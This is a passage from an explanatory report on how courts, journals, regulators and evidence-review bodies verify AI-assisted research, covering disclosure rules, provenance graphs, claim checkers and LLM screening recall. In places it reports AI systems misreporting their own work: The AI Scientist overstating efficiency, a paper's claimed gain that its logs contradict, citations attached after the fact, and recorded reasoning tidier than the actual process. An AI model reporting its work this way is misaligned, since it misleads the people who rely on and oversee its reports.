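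AI-specific rules date quickly. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (September 2025) gives "ChatGPT or Google Bard" as examples of generative AI, although Google had renamed Bard more than a year earlier. General definitions last longer but can be difficult to apply. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* defines generative AI as creating content that is synthesised and not "explicitly retrieved". A legal research service may retrieve a real judgment and put an AI-written summary above it, so a lawyer has to work out which part of the page she relied on.

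Connecticut has nonetheless adopted an AI-specific rule. AABANY's *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes* records that New York's courts sought public comment on Part 161, which also concerns generative AI in court documents. Part 161 does not require anyone to disclose AI use, so a rule can address AI by name without requiring a declaration.

Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires both a declaration and a certificate. Under her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who helped draft a filing must sign a statement of whether they used generative AI. If they did, they must also certify that a human reviewed the AI's text for accuracy, including any text that someone later edited, and that all the citations refer to real authorities. In the earlier example, the lawyer who looked nothing up would only have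 to state that he had not used AI. Rule 11 would still apply to him, but the order would not prompt him to check his cases.

A plaintiff challenged the order, arguing among other things that it compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment and intruded on his confidential preparation for the case. Wang rejected the challenge in April 2026. *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, agreed with her because courts routinely make lawyers disclose details such as a brief's length or who funded it. The ruling settles little about whether the declaration is useful. A judge can check a word count in seconds but usually can't check a statement that nobody used AI.

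### The Civil Justice Council's different rules for argument and evidence

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended declarations for only some documents. It decided in January 2025 to set up a working group under the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, and published an interim report in February 2026. Its final report, published on October 29, 2026, made 15 recommendations. The committee that writes the courts' procedural rules has not yet decided whether to adopt them.

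The Council recommended no declaration of AI use for written argument. This covers statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence, and skeleton arguments, which outline its legal case. The interim report had raised the possibility of making the responsible lawyer declare any AI use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation On Use Of AI* (2026). Most respondents thought lawyers' existing duties were enough, and the Council agreed. The firm's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) adds that the rules should make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each document. Nobody would need the court's permission to use AI.

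The Civil Justice Council recommended requiring witnesses of fact, people who give evidence about what they saw, heard or did, to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Lawyers who sign statements about procedural matters would be exempt. The recommendation goes further than the Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), which proposed that lawyers declare only that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement. Under the final version, the witness would make the declaration, which would also cover AI's influence and apply whether or not the party has a lawyer. The interim report also excluded uses such as transcription and spell checking.

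Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the two definitions. AI generates substantive content when it produces or modifies that content, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". It influences content when it "affects its selection, analysis, development or evaluation" without producing any. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, gives the example of an employee who uses an AI assistant to turn her notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might emphasise some events over others or make one event sound like the cause of another.

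Suppose her notes record that the supplier changed its project manager in March and that the system crashed in April. If the assistant writes that the change of manager caused the crash, it has generated substance. If it only suggests that she start with the change of manager, and she writes the statement herself, it has still influenced the substance. She could not sign the declaration in either case, even if she corrected every spelling mistake and wrong date.

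Evidence is treated differently from argument because a court can check them in different ways. A judge can look up a case cited in a skeleton argument and decide whether it supports the point, and the answer is the same whether a person or a program wrote the sentence. Nobody can look up what a witness remembers, so the court has to rely on her account and on how she answers questions about it. If software has added a cause or a telling detail to that account, she may come to believe she remembers it, and cross-examination may not reveal where it came from.

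The Council compared such use of AI to witness coaching, which English law forbids. According to Lewis Silkin, the Court of Appeal drew the same comparison in R v FGD (2026), a criminal case, and said courts should firmly discourage witnesses from using AI to prepare. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, a rape trial that the judge stopped partway through. The only prosecution witness had a document on their phone that summarised their memory of the night, followed by cross-examination-style questions with suggested answers.

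For witnesses of fact, the declaration works more like a ban than a disclosure. A witness whose statement was shaped by AI cannot admit this and let the judge decide how much it matters, because the only declaration available would be false. The Council would still let her use any tool for other purposes. Legal Futures reports in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) that the Council was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the use itself or the tool.

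Critics can fairly point out that English lawyers have long interviewed witnesses and drafted their statements, and that a lawyer can also emphasise some events over others. Unlike a chatbot, a lawyer has a professional duty not to coach witnesses and can be disciplined for doing so. But a person who cannot afford a lawyer, or who writes English poorly, may use a chatbot for the help a lawyer would otherwise give, and the declaration would take away some of that help without replacing it.

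It may also be difficult to tell when AI has influenced a statement. Lewis Silkin warns that the definition could cover a lawyer's use of AI to analyse interview transcripts or put events in chronological order before the witness's statement is drafted. The witness may not know about this, so her lawyers would have to keep records and tell her. The Council wants the rules to list the activities that can influence a statement.

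That list would largely have to set the rule's scope, as a definition of AI does in other rules, because the Council deliberately avoided a technical definition. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) explains that technology changes quickly, that ordinary software increasingly contains AI, and that parties might spend money arguing over whether a particular tool counted as AI. Asking about the effect on the document avoids those arguments. The parties could argue about the effect instead, but that at least bears on whether the evidence is reliable.

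### Experts have to explain their method

The Council proposed disclosure for expert witnesses rather than a ban, because they give opinions based on specialist knowledge. An expert would have to declare AI use only if AI had generated or influenced the substance of her report. She would then have to explain her method, and why AI was suitable for it, in enough detail for the other side and the court to test her evidence. She would also name the tool if they needed to know it to do so.

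A family court case, Cornwall Council v M and F (2026), shows why this might matter. The council sought care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote several expert reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), her first report did not mention AI. She later said that Microsoft's Copilot had helped her organise information and draft, but had done no analysis, and that she had verified everything. Two later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own wording, including that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. When questioned in court, she said that AI had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the opinions were hers.

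The judge gave her evidence no significant weight, partly because of the AI use and partly because her thinking lacked rigour and clarity. The judge also accepted that help with presentation can be difficult to separate from authorship. A declaration in the first report would have let the parents' lawyers ask about her method earlier. But her first explanation, itself a kind of declaration, understated what AI had done in at least one of the reports. She also said she had verified all the content, which the leftover comments make hard to believe. The court learned more from those comments and from questioning her than from either statement.

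In an earlier case, Abbott v MOD (2026), a court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because nobody could find out how it had been produced. Declaring the tool's name would not have solved that problem.

The Council did recommend that a professional human translator certify the accuracy of any translation, including one made with AI, as the rules already require for witness statements. Unlike most signers, a translator can compare the two texts in full and has the skill to do so.

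The working group's instructions did not cover people without lawyers, but so many respondents raised the issue that the Council called for guidance "as a matter of urgency". AI can help them put a case they could not otherwise have written. It can also produce very long documents, which the other side and the judge have to read. Birss has suggested a strict page limit for setting out a case, which would not require anyone to find out how the person wrote it.

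### What journals ask authors to disclose

Scientific journals rely more on declarations. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has asked authors to disclose when they submit a paper whether they used AI-assisted technology, and to describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper. It asks them to report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures in the methods section. Disclosure in the methods section has the same justification as an expert witness's declaration, since other researchers cannot assess or repeat an analysis without knowing how it was done.

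Publishers' rules on disclosing AI use differ in detail. The journal Science banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then replaced the ban that November with a requirement to disclose AI use, including the tool, its version and the prompts. Nature's publisher asks authors to document their use of language models but exempts copy editing, such as correcting grammar. The publisher Elsevier introduced a template statement for authors to name the tool, explain why they used it, and declare that they reviewed and edited the content "as needed" and take full responsibility for it.

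Elsevier's statement combines a declaration with a weak certificate. The phrase "as needed" lets authors decide how much review was necessary, so they can truthfully sign the statement without having opened every reference. In Stoyanov and Ilieva's notation, a declaration gives readers some information about *O(g)*, the machine's share of the work, but readers of a claim mostly need to know *V(g)*, whether people completed the checks. A general statement about a paper also doesn't identify which of its references an AI system found. An author who asks a deep research agent for 40 references and then writes every sentence herself might reasonably wonder whether she has anything to declare under a policy about writing.

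Requiring declarations may also discourage honesty. If reviewers think less of a paper because its authors mention AI, authors who follow the policy are at a disadvantage to those who use AI without saying so, who usually aren't caught. This is particularly unfair to researchers writing in a second language, who may have used AI only to make their own findings readable. Exempting copy editing protects some of them, but each author then has to judge when editing has become writing.

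A certificate that the authors had opened every source they cite would carry no such stigma, because everyone would sign the same one. Opening every source would be laborious for a review article with several hundred references, and journals would have to decide whether reading an abstract is enough. It may be enough for a passing mention of earlier work, but someone has to read the results to support a claim about the size of an effect.

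## The view that the tool should make every claim traceable

Signatures and certificates put the duty to check on the user. People who hold a third view object that a user can check only what the tool lets her see. Suppose an AI research system reads 60 pages, condenses them into notes and produces a report with 30 links. Unless the user repeats much of the research, she can't tell which passage a sentence came from, what the system discarded or whether two of its sources disagreed. The company that built the system could have made it record all this, so in this view the duty belongs first to the company.

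Rasheed and colleagues argue for this view. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the research took, using only the report, a structured record of its provenance and the cited sources. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs computing experiments and writes papers about them. One of its papers described a new way of training neural networks as more efficient. Accuracy rose, but training needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had gone wrong, about as much work as doing the research by hand.

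The definition makes sense only if it refers to human effort, because a deep research agent finishes in minutes and nobody can verify a long report in seconds.

### What the tool would record

The smallest change is to cite a passage instead of a page. When the system extracts text, it stores the exact words with a permanent identifier that stays with them through every summary and draft. A reader who clicks on the citation then sees the passage. Many current systems don't work this way. In one that Hirsch and colleagues studied, each subagent numbers its references separately, so "source 3" can mean different pages in different notes. The agent that writes the report has to reconcile the numbers, and a mistake attaches a real source to the wrong sentence.

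The system can also save a copy of each page it opens, with the date and time. Web pages change, and without a copy the reader cannot tell an invented quotation from one that the publisher has since removed. Copyright or a subscription contract may prevent the company from showing the whole page to others, but a stored excerpt would often be enough.

A log of searches and rejected sources helps reveal omissions. In the tutoring example, it might show that the system found one of the four trials that found no effect but dropped it because only the abstract was free to read. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar record for scientific research, including the approaches that failed. Its sample entries give each claim's status, such as "hypothesis" or "supported", the result that would refute it, a pointer to the evidence and the claims it depends on. According to one entry,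 documenting dead ends produced the largest accuracy gain in the paper's own tests. This is plausible, since ordinary papers rarely mention failed attempts.

The most ambitious proposal is a provenance graph, a network that connects sources to claims through the reasoning between them. In Rasheed and colleagues' version, a source entry holds an excerpt, an address and a time. A reasoning entry holds an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it. A claim entry holds the statement and its place in the report. Labelled arrows show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each "supports" arrow has a strength between 0 and 1.

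A reader checks a claim by following the arrows backwards. The claim "tutoring raised scores by 12%" might lead her to the inference "tutored pupils' scores rose by 12%, so the effect is 12%", and then to an excerpt that gives the same figure but adds that untutored pupils' scores rose by 11%. She can then see that the excerpt is accurate but the inference is wrong, because it ignores the untutored pupils' gains. An ordinary link would have taken her to the trial, but she would have had to find the mistake herself.

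The idea of making claims traceable is older than language models. Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a project from 2004 that ran yeast experiments automatically and logged its hypotheses and their provenance in a form software could read. *EviGraph* (2026) builds on nanopublications and micropublications, formats that store a scientific claim together with its evidence. It also uses its graph linking findings to claims during the research, so the system can repair a broken link before it writes the paper.

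Numbers that the system calculates itself are the easiest to trace. *VeriGraph* (2026) links every figure in a data analysis to the computation that produced it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of a paper that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment's log records a smaller gain or none. If claims and evidence were stored as linked records, a reviewer could search for every claim marked "unsupported" or "contradicted" and go straight to the log.

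Claims drawn from reading are harder to trace because a system may paraphrase a passage, merge it with others and condense the result before it reaches the report. Matching the report's wording to the source's is then not enough to trace a claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes reliably tracing individual claims to their sources in long runs as an open problem.

Links between the points in a report and earlier research steps are hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is a good reason to record them while the system is working. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tried to reconstruct them for eight research runs. Mechanical rules linked none of the 364 points in the final reports to earlier steps. Adding links that required a judgment about meaning raised the total to 125, about a third. The sources may still have influenced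 the other 239, since the failure partly reflects how little evidence agents leave in their drafts.

### Four measures of traceability

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit a report. In an invented example, a briefing on tutoring makes ten claims. Eight have a complete path from a source through the reasoning to the sentence, and the other two cite nothing. Some claims cite two sources, which makes 12 pairs of claim and source, and the source supports the claim in nine of them. The sources contradict each other on four points, and the briefing mentions one of these. An expert checks five of the claims, which take her 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15 minutes.

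| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | *PCov* = claims with a complete path ÷ all claims | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
| Provenance soundness | *PSnd* = claim–source pairs with *v(c, s)* > *τ* ÷ all such pairs | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | *CTran* = contradictions reported ÷ contradictions among the sources | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Audit effort | *AEff* = total minutes spent checking a sample ÷ claims in the sample | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 minutes |

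In the second formula, *v(c, s)* is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly source *s* supports claim *c*, and *τ* is the lowest score that counts as support. Each field has to set *τ* for itself, and soundness depends heavily on the value it chooses. If nine pairs score above 0.5 but only six score above 0.8, raising *τ* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts soundness from 0.75 to 0.5.

Coverage and soundness are easy to confuse. Rasheed and colleagues, who defined both measures, explain a soundness score in two conflicting ways. In their example, a report with three claims scores 0.25. In the diagram's caption, they explain that one of four citation pairs passed, which fits the formula for soundness. In the main text, they explain that one of four claims has a complete path, which would be coverage, and the report has only three claims.

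A report can also score well and still mislead. The mistaken 12% claim has a complete path, so it counts towards coverage. Soundness gives every citation equal weight, although one of the three bad ones might be the only support for the main recommendation. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources that the system retrieved. If the system missed the four trials that found no effect, the briefing could score a perfect 1 on this measure while omitting the most important evidence.

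Audit effort is the measure closest to what users care about, but measuring it requires paying experts to time themselves. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as a cheaper substitute. That count would treat a 200-page government report and a one-paragraph abstract as equally quick to check, unless the system also cites the relevant passage.

### Software that checks claims

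Measuring soundness means judging every citation, which is too much work to do by hand for thousands of reports, so developers use automated claim checkers. A checker splits the report into separate claims, fetches the passage cited for each and uses a model to test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim too. The model classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, usually with a score.

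Splitting the report into claims that can be tested is hard. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer in which a citation follows the word "tallest". Before testing the claim, the software has to work out that it is "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world".

There is little evidence of how accurate current checkers are in ordinary use. In a small test, the model that marked sentences for Hirsch and colleagues often disagreed with human markers. Ding and colleagues report that in 2023 the makers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Today's models are far more capable, and judging chemistry is harder than comparing a sentence with a passage, so neither result gives the error rate of a current product. A buyer should ask the vendor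 for that rate on documents like her own, with missed errors and false alarms counted separately.

An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, and ten of them lack support. The checker flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags nine of the other 90. The user can then read 17 claims closely instead of 100, although the checker misses two unsupported claims.

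That calculation assumes that the checker can recognise the kinds of mistake the writer makes. If both programs run on similar models, they may misread the same passages. A model that takes "tutored pupils' scores rose by 12%" to be the effect of tutoring when it writes the briefing may well make the same mistake when it checks the briefing. The checker might then catch only two of the ten unsupported claims, and the user would trust the other eight more than if nobody had checked them. Buying the checker from a different company may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

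Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, warn that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review. Their software helps people decide which machine-written papers to read closely, and they tried it on 103 papers from a system that ran for more than 417 hours. An automated reviewer had rated about three-quarters of the papers acceptable. The software relies on those ratings, so its users could fail to read closely the papers whose faults the reviewer had missed.

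Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment avoid this problem. Ordinary software can compare a quotation with the saved page character by character or recalculate a percentage. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. None of these tools can determine whether a court's judgment supports a lawyer's reading of it.

### Citations added after the fact

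A source can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also retrieved the source and the source influenced what it wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The reader sees the same answer and link as if the model had used the page. If a system writes the answer first and adds citations in a separate step, Wallat and colleagues consider those citations unfaithful by design.

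The researchers tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents as part of its answer, which should make faithful citations more likely. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages, and took short phrases from its answers. They then pasted each phrase, without any context, into a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words to an answer it already had. This happened in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when they picked the document at random, 57% when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

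Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they write in the abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often one model cited documents that they had altered to mislead it, so it doesn't measure the model's ordinary citations. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited and call for tests on more models. Still, their experiment shows that a model can produce a plausible link by doing little more than matching words.

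Where the tool got a statement usually makes no difference to a user who only needs to know whether the statement is well supported. A lawyer needs a case that lays down the rule she relies on and is still good law, and the court won't care whether the software learned the rule from that case or remembered it. People also look up references for things they already know.

A list of sources can mislead a user who takes it as a sign of how thorough the research was. If the model assumes that tutoring works and searches for supporting pages, 20 links don't mean it weighed 20 studies, and it may never have looked for trials that found no effect.

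Traceability also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. If the journal retracts the 2021 trial, the department needs to know which of the briefing's conclusions depended on it. The department cannot learn this from citations added afterwards, and the software might just attach another page to the same claim. A tribunal also needs traceability because it has to give its actual reasons for a decision, and a source that software found afterwards played no part in that decision.

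### Objections to recording everything

Rasheed and colleagues argue that readers need to see which source supports which claim even when a report is correct. This is a convincing reply to critics who expect better models to make provenance records unnecessary, since a judge or minister can't accept a claim merely because the system is usually right.

Ordinary logs, which others say are enough, can show which pages the system opened and when, but they do not connect those pages to particular sentences. The evaluators of The AI Scientist had the logs and still needed hours.

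A more serious objection is that tracing every claim takes too many resources. Rasheed and colleagues reply that software can check a graph in milliseconds per claim and that finding errors later takes more resources. That speed is plausible for following a stored link. Judging whether a passage supports a claim takes longer, because a model has to read the passage and, if the claim is important, so does a person. Stoyanov and Ilieva suggest keeping detailed records for central claims and evidence and fewer for routine help with wording, which would reduce the resources needed.

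The reasoning entries in a provenance graph are harder to trust than the excerpts, which a reader can compare with the original page. The model writes the reasoning entries, and it may reach a conclusion one way and record a tidier explanation. The reader can judge whether the recorded inference is sound, which is often all she needs, but she cannot confirm that the model followed it.

A complete record also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the report. Toolmakers can make checking quicker, but they can't force users to open the evidence.

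### The independent-review test in US medical law

US law already gives some toolmakers a reason to show their evidence. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
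3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance dated January 29, 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that the maker state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show the clinician what patient information is missing, such as a test result. The FDA warns against overloading the clinician and suggests putting the most important information first.

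One of the FDA's examples closely resembles an AI research system. The software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It can avoid regulation as a device if it explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarises the strength of each and gives the basis for the ranking. The clinician must also have the time and training to assess the studies. Most research tools don't provide all of this information, particularly the explanation of how they selected their studies.

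Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the evidence and is more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that advises patients also counts as a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

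The maker can either expose the basis of the advice and meet the other three conditions for exemption, or accept regulation as a device, which may mean getting the FDA's clearance or approval before selling the product. The clinician is supposed to review that basis and use her own judgment. But the exemption depends on what the maker intends and provides, so the product keeps it even if a particular clinician never opens a study.

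### The EU's rules for judicial research tools

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including those intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the relevant law and drafts all or part of a judgment. This category does not cover a lawyer who uses a similar tool to prepare a brief, because she is not a judicial authority. The Act does not list ordinary policy briefings as a high-risk use either.

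The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, in this case a court. The provider must design the system to log events automatically and to let a person interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override or stop the system. It must also give the court instructions that explain the system's limits. The court must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and retain the logs it controls for at least six months.

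The Act does not require a system to link each claim to its source. A log of when the system ran each search and which judgments it opened might satisfy the logging rule without showing which passage a sentence in a draft judgment was based on. The design duty could go further than the logging rule, since a judge can hardly interpret a summary of the case law without seeing the cases.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but were postponed to December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance.

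The category's scope is also unclear. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and a company selling legal search software to courts might argue that finding cases is preparation for judging. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them. They state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

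The draft could also affect general-purpose tools. According to DLA Piper (2026), it effectively presumes that a broadly marketed system is intended for high-risk uses unless the provider has consistently excluded them in all its documents. A company that advertises a deep research agent for legal research and public-sector decisions might not avoid this presumption just by forbidding courts from using it in its terms of service.

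The EU and the US treat human review in nearly opposite ways. In the US, software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations can avoid regulation as a device. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that in the EU, involving a person does not change a system's classification, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being classified as high-risk. The American approach gives makers a stronger incentive to show their evidence, but nobody at the FDA checks beforehand whether they have done it well. The European approach keeps the regulator involved, but until December 2027 a court that wants logs or links to source passages will have to ask for them in its contract with the supplier.

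## The view that institutions should check: journals and evidence reviews

Toolmakers can't make anyone open the evidence, so supporters of institutional checking want the organisations that publish research, or base decisions on it, to run their own checks. In science, these organisations include journals, conferences and groups such as Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence for doctors and policymakers.

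The argument applies to honest authors too, because careful people also miss things. Someone screening abstracts reads the summaries of many papers to decide which belong in a review. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, cite a 2020 experiment that put the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at 13% when one person screens alone. That person can't tell which studies she has missed, but an organisation can add a second reader and count how many of them that reader finds.

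The amount of checking should depend on what is at stake. Flemyng and colleagues advise review teams to consider who will use a review, what they will use it for, and how much error they can tolerate. A missing trial in a review of a heart drug could affect thousands of patients, while a false reference in a workshop paper may waste some of a reader's time.

### How a systematic review records its own steps

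Systematic reviews are the most developed form of institutional checking in science, and their procedures predate language models. In medicine, a review typically takes 10 to 14 months and may involve screening tens of thousands of papers, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*.

A team doing an evidence review begins with a protocol, a plan that states the question, the kinds of study the review will include and the outcomes it will compare. Teams usually put the protocol on a public register so that anyone can compare the finished review with the plan. If the protocol for a review of tutoring names exam results as the main outcome, the team can't quietly switch to pupils' confidence when the exam results are disappointing.

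The team then searches several databases and records the exact search terms and the date, so others can repeat the search. After removing duplicates, two people read each title and abstract without seeing each other's decisions, then settle any disagreements, sometimes with a third person. They read the remaining papers in full and record why they exclude any.

The team then copies results from each study into a form designed beforehand, a step called data extraction. A second person usually checks the entries or fills in a separate form. The published review includes a flow diagram showing how many records the search found, how many the team removed at each stage and how many studies were left.

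A reader who notices that a trial is missing can use these records to find out whether the search missed it, the screeners rejected it or the full paper failed one of the criteria. The procedure still can't find a trial that nobody published or registered.

### Which steps AI may take over

Reviews that take a year risk being out of date when they appear. The New Republic reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews often were. This gives review organisations a strong reason to use AI, especially for screening.

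In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position on the use of AI in evidence reviews. Authors remain responsible for their reviews, but before they rely on an AI tool they must also demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People must oversee the tool, and authors must report any use of it to make or suggest a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible.

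The position draws on Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), a set of guidance papers by more than 30 authors. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, explain its distinction between verification and validation. A person verifies an AI system's output by checking it directly, for instance by reading and correcting a draft protocol. A team validates a tool by testing how well it performs on the kind of work in the review. RAISE recommends verification when AI drafts text, helps frame the question or translates a search for another database, and validation when AI is used for screening, data extraction or quality assessment. Validation makes sense for screening because rereading every abstract to verify the tool's decisions would save no time.

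The version of RAISE that Cochrane reproduces permits deep research agents such as Elicit and Undermind for getting a sense of the literature at an early stage, but not for "any formal evidence retrieval". An agent's results depend heavily on which databases it can reach. It may also search differently each time, which would prevent another team from repeating the search.

Before a tool takes over screening, the team needs evidence of how it performs on a similar task. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, illustrates one difficulty with two medical students. One scored 95% in an exam after seeing a leaked copy, and the other scored 68% without cheating. The first student's mark is a poor measure of what he knows. Similarly, a language model may have been trained on a published review, including its list of studies, so a high score on that review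 is weak evidence that the model can screen studies for a new one.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz also tell teams to consider rejecting a tool if nobody has published a relevant test of it, if the only evidence comes from its developer, or if people can't audit its decisions. A tool with gaps in its evidence may still be useful with extra safeguards, such as having it suggest which abstracts to keep while people make the decisions.

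### When five missing studies change the answer

Suppose a search for research on tutoring returns 5,000 records, and 100 of them are relevant trials. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps. A screener that keeps 95 of the 100 has a recall of 95% and loses five trials. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here because a screener that rejected all 5,000 records would be right 98% of the time but lose all 100 trials.

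Losing five of 100 trials often makes little difference. Suppose all 100 are the same size and the average gain across them is 10 points on a test. Even if the five lost trials had found no gain, the other 95 would average about 10.5 points.

The loss matters much more if one of the five is very large. Suppose 99 trials had 100 pupils each and found an average gain of 10 points, while one trial had 20,000 pupils and found no gain. Weighting each trial by its number of pupils gives:

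(99 × 100 × 10 + 20,000 × 0) ÷ (9,900 + 20,000) ≈ 3.3 points

Without the large trial, the estimate is 10 points, three times as high. Some statistical methods give large trials less weight than this, which would narrow the difference, but a minister deciding whether to pay for tutoring would still want to know about that trial.

Missing five studies could also remove all the evidence on one part of the question. If only five trials followed pupils for more than a year, and their abstracts describe "long-term follow-up" without mentioning tutoring, the screener could miss all five and still have 95% recall. The review would then report that no trial had measured lasting effects. A team testing a screener should therefore check which studies it missed as well as how many.

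Adding a second screener reduces the number of relevant studies missed if the team keeps every record that either screener selects. Suppose a person misses 13% of relevant studies and a tool misses 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.65% of them. The real figure will probably be higher, because both may miss a study with a vague abstract. Under this rule, the tool cannot exclude a study that the person would have kept, but it can add irrelevant ones to read.

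Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI in this way for rapid reviews, which are shortened reviews in which one person often screens alone. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious arrangement, in which GPT-5 assessed full papers alongside two people.

### How good a screening tool has to be

Tests of language models as screeners have produced very different results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review that used models to help with its own screening, Llama 3.3 reached 67.5%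 and Llama 4 Scout 80%. The review concluded that neither model could safely exclude studies on its own. More recent models may do better, but a team can't assume that a good result on one subject will carry over to another.

The wording of instructions also affects how many relevant studies a model finds. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four reviews published after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have learned the answers from them. Recall averaged 83.6% but varied widely. The prompts with the best F1 score, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of selected records that are relevant), would have saved more than eight weeks of work, but their recall was only 72.2%. In the tutoring review, that would mean losing about 28 of the 100 trials. F1 is a poor guide for screening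 because it gives too little weight to missed studies. People may never see those studies again, while irrelevant papers that slip through only take time to discard.

Validating a tool within a review can require a lot of human screening. Suppose the tutoring team screens a random sample of 500 records by hand. About two in every 100 records are relevant, so the sample will contain only about ten relevant records, and a tool that finds all ten could still have a true recall of around 70%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the team would need a sample with 59 relevant records, and the tool would have to find them all. The team would have to screen about 2,950 of the 5,000 records to get that sample. Small reviews will therefore often have to rely on tests from similar reviews or keep a person screening every record.

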